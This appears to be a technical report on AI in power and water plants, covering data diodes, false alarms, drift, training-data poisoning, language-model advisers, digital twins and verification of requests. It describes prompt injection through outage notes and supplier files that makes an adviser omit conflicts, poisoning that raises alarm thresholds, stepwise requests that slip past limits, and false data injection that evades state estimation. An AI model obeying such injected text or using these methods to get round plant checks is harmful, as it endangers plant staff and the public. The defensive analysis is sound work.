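A one-way gateway restricts traffic only on its own connection. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2019) describes a remote monitoring service for thermal power plants that uses a data diode to send data out. For flexibility, the same equipment allows limited communication into the plant through a serial cable. This may be a reasonable compromise if the cable carries only a few fixed messages, but communication with the plant as a whole is no longer one-way.

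Vendor access is a more common problem. The company that made the generator may have a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets its technicians work remotely. NCSC gives the example of a plant without internal network barriers, where a contractor connecting to one machine can reach all the others. An intruder with the contractor's password could do the same, however carefully the maintenance model was separated. NCSC recommends a single access point in the buffer zone for all vendors, with each connection enabled only while needed.

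ASD's ACSC points out that a 5-megawatt solar farm connected to a transmission company's control network is as useful to an attacker as a route into that network as a 2-gigawatt power station. Some small generators have permanent links to overseas vendors.

Cloud services vary in the access they need. AVEVA, which supplies software to Ontario Power Generation, says cloud systems connect the utility's monitoring team with staff at its sites. A cloud model that only receives exported data has no more access than a model in the office. If the vendor also installs a program in the plant that accepts instructions from the cloud, the service has a route back into the plant. The word "monitoring" in a contract is not enough to establish whether such a route exists. In an interview with POWER, a Siemens Energy manager describes remote centres that monitor, diagnose and control power plants.

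A maintenance project can give attackers new ways into a network. KHNP fitted wireless vibration sensors to 24 machines at one reactor and planned to install more elsewhere. Radio signals pass through a site's fences and walls, and NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram. Connecting such sensors to a monitoring network separate from the control network would limit the damage if someone broke in through one.

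### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a perfect one-way gateway, the model can be wrong. Suppose 2 of a company's 100 generators will fail within the next 30 days. The model predicts 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators.

On average, the model correctly flags 1.8 of the 2 failing generators. It also flags 5% of the 98 healthy ones, which is 4.9 false alarms. Only 1.8 of the 6.7 alarms are real, or about 27%. If *p* is the share of machines that will fail, *d* the share of failures the model detects and *f* the share of healthy machines it wrongly flags, the general formula is:

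share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| The model catches every failure | 2.0 | 4.9 | 29% |
| The model wrongly flags only 1% of healthy machines | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Only 1 generator in 100 will fail | 0.9 | 5.0 | 15% |

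Healthy machines greatly outnumber failing ones, so catching more failures barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more. A vendor who advertises "90% detection" has therefore left out the false-alarm rate, which matters most for the staff's workload.

An alarm that is right 27% of the time can still be useful. A flagged generator is about 13 times as likely to fail as an average one, which easily justifies checking it with a second sensor. The alarm alone does not justify replacing the generator, because most flagged generators are healthy. The joint guidance warns against such premature replacement.

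The problem grows with the size of the fleet. KHNP prevented 14 failures in a year, slightly more than one a month among 12,387 machines. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of the machines each month would produce about 620 false alarms, far too many for six people to investigate properly. The comparison is rough, because the centre also looks for minor faults, but a system on this scale needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

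Companies should also ask what period an error rate covers, because 5% a day is very different from 5% a month. If a model checked each generator daily and had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy one each time, it would flag 79% of healthy generators at least once in 30 days. Real errors tend to recur on the same machines, so the actual share would be lower.

Past data can help engineers reduce false alarms safely. A temperature monitoring system at Ontario Power Generation produced 150 nuisance alarms a day. The company's engineers simulated the alarm logic, tried different settings on historical readings and reported a reduction to about zero. Anyone making such a change should also test the new settings on records of real faults, because the easiest way to eliminate false alarms is to make the system less sensitive.

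### Model drift

A model's error rates can rise after the company has measured them if new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. This loss of accuracy is called model drift. Cho and Lee warn in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends* that models for diagnosing faults in nuclear plants may perform worse in real plants for this reason.

Maintenance is one cause. Agarwal and colleagues note that replacing or refurbishing a pump or motor usually changes its normal readings. Suppose a bearing used to run at 60°C and the model raises an alarm at 70°C. If a new bearing normally runs at 68°C, a warm day may set off false alarms. If it runs at 52°C, it has to heat up by 18 degrees before the model raises an alarm, which may be too late. The second case is harder to notice because the model raises no alarm in the meantime.

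Agarwal and colleagues suggest using language-processing software to find such replacements in work orders, whose wording and detail vary. The company can then compare the model's predictions with actual readings after each repair. If they differ consistently, it should confirm that the repaired machine is healthy before setting a new baseline. A model that retrains automatically on recent data could learn to treat the signs of a slowly failing bearing as normal.

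The joint guidance recommends monitoring the model's downtime predictions with statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range. This would probably catch a sudden rise in predicted failures after a software update. It is less likely to catch gradual drift, so engineers should also test the model regularly on a fixed set of past faults.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model later gives wrong answers. It can take very little. Suppose a bearing's healthy vibration averages 2.0 millimetres per second, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2. Engineers set the alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 2.6 millimetres per second.

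An intruder now replaces 5% of the "healthy" records with readings of 4.0. The average rises only to 2.1, but the standard deviation more than doubles to 0.48, and the alarm level rises to about 3.5, so the bearing can vibrate far more than before without triggering a warning. A mistake, such as labelling data from a damaged bearing as healthy, would have the same effect.

Real maintenance models are more complex, and the joint guidance gives no figures for how much altered data would stop one from detecting faults. Still, the example suggests a defence, which is to base the alarm level on the median, or middle value, and the typical distance from it. The median would hardly change, so the alarm level would stay close to the original.

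A one-way gateway only partly protects the training data. An intruder in the office network cannot reach the original historian but may be able to change the copy. Work orders are also a target, because models learn from them which machines had faults. The plant could send a digital fingerprint of each day's records through the gateway, and the company could detect changes to the copy by storing the fingerprint where ordinary office accounts cannot alter it and checking the copy against it. Fingerprints cannot detect readings that were false before the historian stored them, which is a more serious problem for models that can request changes to a plant.

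KHNP's method of comparing a machine with similar ones at other reactors offers another check. If one pump's alarm level is far above those of its counterparts, engineers can look for altered data as well as a mechanical cause. But the comparison depends on keeping data from all 26 reactors in one system, where an intruder could alter the records of many plants at once. CISA and its partners warn that such central collections also help attackers plan more precise physical damage.

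The guidance also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. This helps investigators find out when its behaviour changed. To undo the damage, the company needs an older copy of the data and model that it knows is sound.

### Missed failures

In the example of 100 generators, the model misses one failure in ten. Some misses occur because no sensor measures the part that breaks. Ontario Power Generation planned to cover more types of failure by adding equipment including vibration probes, battery monitors and sensors for gases dissolved in transformer oil. Other faults may be too rare to appear in the training data. Some may develop in hours, so no model could give 30 days' notice of them.

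A count of prevented failures also leaves out the failures the model missed. After every unplanned breakdown, the company should check whether the model gave a warning and, if not, whether the sensors recorded any sign of trouble.

Learning the true detection rate this way may take a long time. A model that catches only 70% of failures still has about a 15% chance of catching at least nine of the first ten. A small utility with one or two breakdowns a year could wait many years for a reliable figure. It can pool records with other utilities that own the same type of machine, but differences in the machines' age and use will make the comparison less exact.

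A company should keep its existing inspections and vibration alarms until it has enough evidence. It should also keep the generator's safety instrumented system independent of the model, so that a missed warning leads to an unplanned shutdown rather than a destroyed machine.

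## Language models that advise control-room staff and find faults

When a maintenance model warns of a failure within 30 days, engineers have time to check the warning. Staff have less time to check a language model's advice on daily operations, and its written answers are harder to score than a probability. Two deployments in California show what companies use these language models for and how much they trust them.

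### Outage requests on the California grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of the state and parts of Nevada. The owners of power lines and power stations send it a request when they want to take equipment out of service for repairs. The industry calls this an outage, although customers normally keep their power. CAISO processes hundreds of outages a day, and its staff check each one against past records, operating procedures and calculations of the effect on the grid. If staff mistakenly allowed two lines that back each other up to be out at the same time, the loss of a third might overload the rest.

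In 2025 CAISO began piloting Genie, a system from the software company OATI that helps with these checks. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes several AI agents with narrow jobs. One reads new requests, including the free-form notes attached to them, and flags possible discrepancies. Another looks for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries for the departments that review requests.

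Staff can also type questions, such as which requests could limit a certain transmission path tomorrow. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot, the answers include references to particular requests and procedures. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model as the basis for its answer.

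Genie runs in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's data. It recommends next steps, and CAISO's staff make the final decision. Neither account mentions any way for it to approve a request or operate a switch. Its errors can therefore reach the grid only through a person. For example, Genie could overlook a note about a neighbouring line, and a busy engineer could then approve the request.

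The pilot has moved slowly. In July 2025 staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to make the system available in CAISO's outage software by December. In December CAISO's chief executive still called it a pilot (Mainzer, 2025, in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). *Here, at last* (2026), DISTRIBUTECH's conference programme for February 2026, described Genie as "being developed" with CAISO, and no later announcement appears to confirm routine use.

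CAISO's first measure of the pilot's success is how long staff take to review an outage. An engineer who approved every suggestion without reading it would score best on that measure, so CAISO would also need to count the mistakes that reviewers miss, with and without Genie.

### Document search at a nuclear plant

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant has about 2 billion pages of documents, according to OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its staff spend an estimated 15,000 hours a year searching them. A problem with one valve took 181 working days to investigate.

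The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), bought a search system called Neutron Enterprise from a local start-up, Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the system runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay on site. The first users searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E then planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports. Kell's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* reports that PG&E completed the full deployment in autumn 2025, giving 1,300 employees access to more than 9,000 operating and maintenance procedures.

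Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, told Business Insider (2026) that a team could now collect the documents for a valve repair in 40 days instead of about 180. This is the customer's own estimate, but half that saving would still be useful.

Neutron produces search results and short summaries, which a worker uses to find and read the procedure before doing the job. Zawalick calls it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". A summary can be wrong, but as The Markup points out, it does not change the document. This protects the plant as long as workers open the document. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, argues that the search carries little risk because workers can return to the old method if the AI finds nothing. That fallback helps only when the worker notices the failure. A search that returns nine of the ten relevant procedures looks complete, and the missing one may contain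 the instruction to relieve the pressure before opening the valve.

A state safety committee learned of the project from the press, sent a representative on two visits and reported no safety concerns. Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now".

In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon expanded beyond Diablo Canyon by offering an assistant called NIVA to the whole US nuclear fleet (World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). NIVA answers questions about industry guidance and finds records of similar events at other plants. The company is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and plans to pilot it in late 2026.

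IEEE Spectrum reports that most of the 94 US reactors have adopted some form of AI, and that the language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations" (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026)). The models may have no network connection to plant operations, but they can still affect them through the advice they give staff. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as an aid to decision-making and problem-solving, and a troubleshooting assistant would suggest why a machine in use has developed a fault.

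### From alarms to a diagnosis

To find a fault, a language model needs current alarms and measurements as well as documents. Suppose a water pumping station raises an alarm for low outlet pressure. Ordinary software can collect the other alarms from the last few minutes, sort them and use a plan of the pipes to identify the equipment connected to the pump. It then searches the manual and old work orders for similar symptoms. The language model uses all of this to list possible causes, with the evidence for each.

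A blocked inlet and a burst main can both lower a pump's outlet pressure, but a blockage reduces the flow through the pump, while a burst downstream usually increases it. The assistant can therefore help most by pointing staff to the flow meter. If it confidently diagnoses a burst main without mentioning the meter, staff may send a repair crew to the wrong place.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, has built aLLarMa, an assistant of this kind for grid alarms. As EPRI (2026) describes it, staff ask a question in plain English and get a diagram of the equipment, a table of results and a written explanation. They can ask it to list "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly and make more important ones harder to notice. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions. A utility can run it on a laptop with a downloadable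 model and no internet connection.

EPRI says that the design keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers. The claim about hallucinations is too strong, because even when the database returns exactly the records requested, the language model can still misinterpret the question or explain the result incorrectly. The table is the better safeguard because staff can check the explanation against it. EPRI's presentation gives no accuracy figures.

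Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a separate diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI that presents faults clearly to nuclear plant staff (Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*). This combination lets engineers test the diagnosis separately from the wording. Oxford (2025), in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, makes a stronger claim for a language model alone, reporting that a nuclear language model solved a long-standing problem with a feedwater pump in Texas. One success, without a count of wrong diagnoses, does not show how often staff could rely on the model.

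*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical results for using a language model to help choose a response to a problem, rather than to find its cause. The study used recorded data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore. A forecasting model predicted a tank's water level. When the forecast passed a critical limit, a language model received the recent trend and extracts from a manual, and proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The system discarded any proposal that added water or broke fixed limits, estimated the effect of the others and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak level.

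The researchers simulated 15 attacks, divided equally among sudden spikes, slow drifts and noisy readings. The system kept the tank below the limit in only five of them, compared with four and two for two older types of forecasting model used in its place. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer one might propose better actions.

The system carried out no physically invalid action, but the way it checks proposals limits what this means. If *y* is the forecast level at time step *t*, counted from zero, and the proposal drains *m* millimetres per step for *d* steps, the program calculates:

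new forecast = *y* − *m*(*t* + 1) while the tank is draining, and *y* − *md* afterwards

Every proposed drain that passes the fixed limits lowers the forecast water level, so the calculation can rank the proposals but can never show that one would make things worse. It also assumes that the valve opens, so if the valve were stuck shut, the program would predict a falling level while the real tank overflowed. A better check would compare the forecast with the actual level a few steps later and alert staff if the water had not started to fall.

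### Which objections survive better models

CISA and its partners strongly advise against using language models in safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Both objections weaken as models improve, and recent measurements show large differences between models.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses at questions it cannot answer correctly instead of declining to answer them. The table gives its results from October and November 2026. The last column is an illustration that assumes every model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on some of the other 20.

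| Model | Guesses when it cannot answer correctly | False answers per 100 questions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 0.8 |

These questions test general knowledge, and a model given the right manual should do better. But a company that chooses a model for its overall ability could get one that rarely indicates when it lacks an answer. The company should test models on questions about its own plant, including some that the documents do not answer.

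Other objections apply however accurate the model is. A safety function has to respond to the same condition in the same way every time, but a language model's answers vary, so two engineers who describe the same alarm may get different advice. A company can reduce the randomness, but a small change in wording or the vendor's next update may still change the answer.

Speed is another constraint. Genie has hours to comment on tomorrow's outages, but a protective relay must act within milliseconds. Faster computers will help, but more accurate models are often larger and slower.

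The hardest objection to remove is that a model's reliability is difficult to prove. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies. Even if the model makes no mistakes in testing, the company needs about 30,000 independent test cases, because a model with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass *n* tests with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. The cases also have to resemble real emergencies, and most plants have few records of these. After a model update, the company would have to repeat the tests or show that the old results still apply.

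The agencies' advice is therefore likely to still apply to models much better than today's. It allows models to advise staff, but whether a model is only advising depends on how staff use its answers. If a technician asks an assistant whether a pipe is safe to open and acts on the answer without reading a gauge, the model has in effect made the safety decision.

### Prompt injection through ordinary documents

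An attacker can also make an advisory model give wrong advice through prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI.

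Genie reads notes that outside companies attach to their outage requests, and a fault-finding assistant may read manuals from suppliers or reports from contractors. An attacker who can write in such a document, even without access to the plant, could add an instruction to the model, for example to leave a certain conflict out of its summary. The person who reads the summary may never open the note. The published accounts of Genie do not describe an attack of this kind or any specific defence against one.

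Keeping the model on site, as PG&E does, keeps documents from leaving the plant, but a supplier's file can still bring in text written to manipulate the model.

- A company can separate trusted from untrusted text. Approved procedures go in one collection, and outside notes pass through a program that copies only the expected facts, such as equipment number, date and reason, into fixed fields. The adviser then never sees the original wording. The price is that it may lose the odd remark that an experienced engineer would have noticed. Merely labelling a note as untrusted is weaker, since the model may ignore the label.
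- The adviser should have few tools. If it cannot send email, open web links or change records, a successful injection can produce bad advice but cannot carry plant data away or alter the evidence. Systems that do act need rules for credentials and approval as well.
- Ordinary software can check the adviser's statements against plant data. If the summary describes a breaker as open, the program can compare this with the supervisory system and show any mismatch.

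Such checks catch false statements more easily than omissions. To find what a summary has left out, the software needs its own list of what should be there, such as every active high-priority alarm or every outage planned nearby. It can then show staff the missing items without using the language model.

### How well people check the advice

CAISO and PG&E both rely on a person to make the final decision, and in some cases the law requires human oversight. How well this protects against errors depends on how likely the person is to notice them.

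Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Students are not trained control-room staff, but the same group of researchers had found similar errors among professional pilots.

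A more accurate model can still lead to more bad decisions if staff trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of decisions are bad. A new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but staff have come to trust it and catch only 40% of the errors, so the share of bad decisions rises to 1.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company has to measure the model and its users together. Staff who rely on a model can also lose the skill to work without it. A New York audit has already warned of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

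Heavy alarm loads make it harder to check an assistant's output. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two members of staff faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales, or about one every two and a half seconds. An assistant that grouped those alarms by cause might have helped them a great deal, but nobody would have had time to check whether it had put an important alarm in the wrong group. An assistant should therefore sort alarms without hiding any, and the most serious ones should reach the screen by a route that bypasses the model.

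Screen design can also help staff check an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion just came with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. In a control room, an engineer could record a probable cause before seeing the assistant's, at least for faults that allow a few minutes. The screen could then show the live reading and the relevant passage of the manual next to the advice, so that the engineer can check it without searching for them.

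A company can test this before it relies on an AI adviser. CAISO has a training simulator with 18 consoles, according to Mainzer. Trainers could plant errors in the adviser's recommendations there and count how many of them staff catch on a quiet shift and during a simulated storm. If staff catch too few during the storm, the company could switch off the suggestions in emergencies and keep only the search function.

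Some decisions leave no time for a person to check the model's advice. If a tank will overflow in 20 seconds, nobody can read an explanation, find the manual and compare a second sensor. An approval button adds almost no protection in that case, so the plant needs a separate level switch that stops the pump automatically.

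## Digital twins that request changes to a plant

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical asset, such as a pump or a whole waterworks, that engineers keep up to date with data from the asset. They use it to test changes before making them on the machinery. AI can supply part of the model or choose which changes to propose. With an advisory model, staff carry out any suggestions themselves. Some digital twins instead send proposed changes to the plant, where a person or a program can refuse them.

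### Three kinds of model and the access each needs

Vendors use "digital twin" loosely. *Process-X* (IEB Media, 2025), an article by the network equipment maker Moxa, applies the term to a standardised electronic record of a device, which need not simulate anything. A company offered a twin should therefore ask which way the data flow, because this determines the access the twin needs.

A water company's engineers can build a computer model of its pipes from drawings and run it without live data. Strictly, this is a simulation. It needs no connection to the plant, but it cannot reflect a valve that has since stuck. If the plant also sends it live readings, the model can follow the real network, and it needs the same read access as a maintenance model. A digital twin that sends changes back also needs the right to submit requests. It does not need the right to write to a controller, and that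 right would let it bypass every check on its requests.

| Kind of model | Data flow | Access it needs | What an intruder who took it over could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without live data | None | A copy of drawings and old records | Steal the plant's design |
| Fed one way | Plant to model | Read access to a copy of live readings | Also steal live data and mislead staff |
| Sends changes back | Both directions | Also the right to request changes to named setpoints | Also make any change that the checks allow |

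### A second channel for plant data

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, designed the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) as a way to add such models to existing plants. Its members include chemical and pharmaceutical companies, whose plants use similar controllers and instruments to waterworks. NOA leaves the control system in place and sends extra data to monitoring and optimisation software through a second channel. NAMUR says this has no impact on the automation system. *MTP and NOA* (2021), a joint report by NAMUR and three other German industry bodies, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, goes further and says that the channel "cannot affect" the system's "availability or security under any circumstances".

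An installation at Bayer's chemical site in Dormagen, Germany, suggests that a system may need to send commands to instruments even if it only monitors them. Many instruments there report a measurement as an electric current, and a protocol called HART adds a digital signal to the same wire. According to Beckhoff, which supplied the equipment, an isolator separates the digital signal, so the measurement still reaches the control system by its old route. A small added computer then collects information about the instrument's condition, which requires sending it commands. HART also includes commands that change an instrument's settings, so a company that copies this design should check that the isolator or the computer blocks them.

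NOA divides the plant and its software into three security zones: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on the company's premises, and monitoring and optimisation elsewhere, such as in a cloud. A security gateway passes data out of the core zone. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) lists one-way flow without a return path among the gateway's basic requirements and describes two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, for different security levels. A buyer should still ask whether a product enforces the one-way flow in hardware or only in software.

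Companies have mostly used NOA to read data. According to the joint report, Bayer was using it in 2021 to collect condition data from more than 4,000 measuring points, which could save a six-figure sum in euros. That is a modest €25 to €250 per point, and the return depends on cheap installation. IEB Media reports that engineers were connecting an existing plant's instruments to NOA in 2025 as part of a pilot at the Höchst industrial park.

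### The way back into the plant

NOA's return path is a function called verification of request. The joint report says it is "capable of closing optimisation cycles", which means software outside the control system could adjust the process and then see the result. NAMUR set out the function in recommendation NE 178, which NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates to March 2025.

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype built from a published account of the draft. The prototype controls a single water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. An outside program may ask it only to open or close the inlet valve.

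1. The program proves its identity to a verification server with a digital certificate.
2. The verification server checks whether this program may make this request, using true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. The server translates the request into a specific change, "close valve 0041", and passes it to a second server, which finds the matching variable in the control system.
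4. The second server checks that the plant is ready, including whether any staff who must be present are there.
5. It reads the tank level and refuses the request if the level is below the midpoint of the permitted range, because the water supply might never return.
6. If every check succeeds, the second server sends the change to the control system.

A request that involves several changes must be accepted or rejected as a whole, so the plant never carries out only part of it. The servers keep a timestamped record of each request and reply. They also tell the sender whether the request succeeded, but Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* notes that this feedback does not reveal how the plant works internally. A program that fails the identity check gets no reply.

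The digital twin never communicates with the second server, so an intruder who takes over the twin has to get a request past both servers. An intruder who takes over the verification server still has to pass the second server's checks. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in the second server or the controller.

Refusing a request can also cause harm. If the incoming water is contaminated, closing the inlet valve is the right action even when the tank is nearly empty, but the prototype's rule would block it. Control-room staff therefore need a way to close the valve themselves.

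The return path also weakens the protection that a one-way gateway provides. Requests cannot travel through a gateway that only lets data out, so the company has to open another route. The plant's safety then depends partly on software that could contain flaws. A company that expects only a few requests a day could instead show them on a screen outside the control network and have staff enter the accepted ones by hand.

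Pakala and Diedrich report that NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step without human involvement. The twin and the plant would then form a slow control loop of the kind that the joint guidance advises companies to limit, and only the checking program could stop a bad change.

The technology is still being developed. Weber's *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off* describes plans for a pilot plant whose results would lead to certification tests for NOA products. In December 2025, PROFIBUS and PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) sought members for a new working group on verification of request. ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim* reports a meeting that month to plan specifications and tests for 2026. No published account appears to describe a production plant that accepts changes from a twin in this way.

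### One request for more pressure

NE 178 gives the order of the checks, but each company has to choose its own limits. Another helpful recommendation, NE 194, covers advanced control software that sends values to a control system from outside. According to NAMUR, it calls for configurable limits on these values, on how fast they change and on "freeze times", which presumably catch a value that has stopped updating. It also requires a watchdog, which detects when the outside software has stopped working, and a fallback for when the software is switched off.

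Suppose the water company holds the pressure in a main at 5.3 bar. The permitted range is 5.0 to 6.0 bar, and one request may change the setpoint by at most 0.1 bar. The next table shows what happens to two requests at each check. The checks cover the two recommendations, the age of the data and approval by staff.

| Check | Rule in this example | Request for 5.8 bar | Request for 5.4 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
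| Sender | The certificate belongs to the pressure twin | Passes | Passes |
| Variable | This twin may change only this setpoint | Passes | Passes |
| Range | 5.0 to 6.0 bar | Passes | Passes |
| Size of change | At most 0.1 bar | Refused, since the change is 0.5 | Passes |
| Plant state | All pumps are healthy and no crew is working on the main | Not reached | Passes |
| Age of data | The twin's readings are less than 60 seconds old | Not reached | Passes |
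| Staff | Control-room staff approve | Not reached | Passes |

If *s* is the current setpoint and *q* the requested one, the two numerical rules are:

5.0 ≤ *q* ≤ 6.0 and |*q* − *s*| ≤ 0.1

A pressure of 5.8 bar is acceptable for this main, but a sudden jump to it could send a pressure surge through the pipes. A company that checked only whether the requested pressure was within range would have allowed the jump.

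The sender check confirms which program sent the request, but an intruder who controls the twin can pass it by using the twin's certificate. Repeated refusals may be the earliest sign of an intruder or a faulty model. After several refusals, the verification server should block the twin and alert staff, which would also stop an intruder from finding the limits by trial and error.

The plant should check for itself how old the twin's data is. Readings can go missing at a one-way gateway, so the twin might base a request on a pressure reading taken before a pump failed. Each request should include the time of the oldest reading it is based on.

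A request from the digital twin should also state the new value rather than the size of the change. Suppose the pressure is 5.3 and a network fault delivers the request twice. "Set the pressure to 5.4" would still leave it at 5.4, but "raise the pressure by 0.1" would raise it to 5.5.

Staff approval works best for rare or large changes. A twin that requested a change every five minutes would send 96 requests in an eight-hour shift, and staff would probably soon approve them out of habit. The company could let the program accept small changes and send anything unusual to a person.

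### Harm from permitted steps

The twin that failed to raise the pressure setpoint to 5.8 bar in one request can still do it in five. It requests 5.4 bar, then 5.5, and so on, and every request is within both limits. At one request a minute, this would take five minutes.

A limit on total change closes this gap. If the setpoint may move by no more than 0.2 bar in any hour, the same rise takes at least two hours, which gives staff time to notice it. The program has to count both increases and decreases toward the limit. Otherwise the twin could raise the pressure by 0.1 bar one minute and lower it by 0.1 bar the next, putting the pump and pipes through 30 cycles an hour with no net change.

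Requests that are safe separately can be harmful in combination. One twin might raise the pump pressure while another, which manages leaks, closes a valve. Together, these changes might push the pressure in a low-lying street above what its pipes can withstand. NE 178's rule that a request must pass as a whole does not prevent this, because these are two requests. The checking program would need to predict the combined effect of all recent changes and compare it with the limits of the pipes. It should use a model that engineers have built separately from the twins, since a shared model could contain the same mistake.

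A correct request may also reach the wrong equipment. The second server in the prototype relies on a list that matches each valve to a variable in the control system. If the list confuses the inlet with the outlet, every check can pass and the wrong valve will still close. Compiling these lists for old plants is slow, and AI is starting to do some of the work. IEB Media describes KI-sy Twin, a German research project that uses large language models to create device records and map a plant's structure. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI-sy Twin* lists fully automated creation of twins for existing plants among the project's goals. The project's demonstration equipment follows NOA's security design and includes a certified firewall, but a firewall cannot detect that a valve has been matched to the wrong variable. Before a twin may request changes, someone should operate each valve on its list and confirm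 that the right one moves.

### False measurements

All these checks assume that the plant's readings are true. What happens when they are false depends on where the intruder changes them.

Suppose the real pressure and the setpoint are both 5.9 bar, and an intruder in the office network alters the twin's copy of the data to show 5.3 bar. The twin then requests a setpoint of 5.4 bar. If the checking program compares this with the plant's own setpoint, it finds a change of 0.5 bar and rejects the request, but if it uses the current value supplied by the twin, it finds a change of only 0.1 bar and accepts.

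An intruder who alters the reading before it reaches the controller can do more. Suppose the altered reading is 0.6 bar too low. The controller holds the reading at 5.3 bar, so the real pressure is 5.9 bar. The twin requests 5.4 and then 5.5 bar, and both requests pass. The real pressure rises to 6.1 bar, above the permitted maximum, while every screen shows 5.5 bar.

Several sensors make this harder, because the software can check whether their readings agree. Control centres for power grids do this with state estimation, which combines many measurements into one best estimate of the grid's condition. If a measurement is too far from what the estimate implies, the software treats it as faulty. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can defeat this test.

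In the simplified model that they attacked, the measurements follow the equation:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of measurements and *x* is the state, a smaller set of quantities from which engineers can calculate the rest. The matrix *H* describes how each measurement depends on the state, and *e* stands for small random errors. The usual estimate of the state is the one that makes the squared errors as small as possible:

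*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

The error check looks at the residual, the difference between the real measurements and those the estimate implies:

*r* = *z* − *Hx̂*

The attacker now picks any shift *c* and adds *Hc* to the measurements. The new estimate is:

(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

The new residual is:

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*

The estimate has moved by exactly *c*, but the residual is unchanged. A stricter alarm threshold does not help, because the alarm would go off just as often without the attack. Giving more weight to the more accurate meters changes the formula for the estimate but leads to the same result.

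Three flow meters on one pipe show the effect. The state is the flow, a single number, and the estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Case | Readings (litres per second) | Estimate | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| The attacker adds 3 to one meter | 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| The attacker adds 3 to all meters | 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
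| The attacker adds 3 to two meters but cannot alter the third | 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

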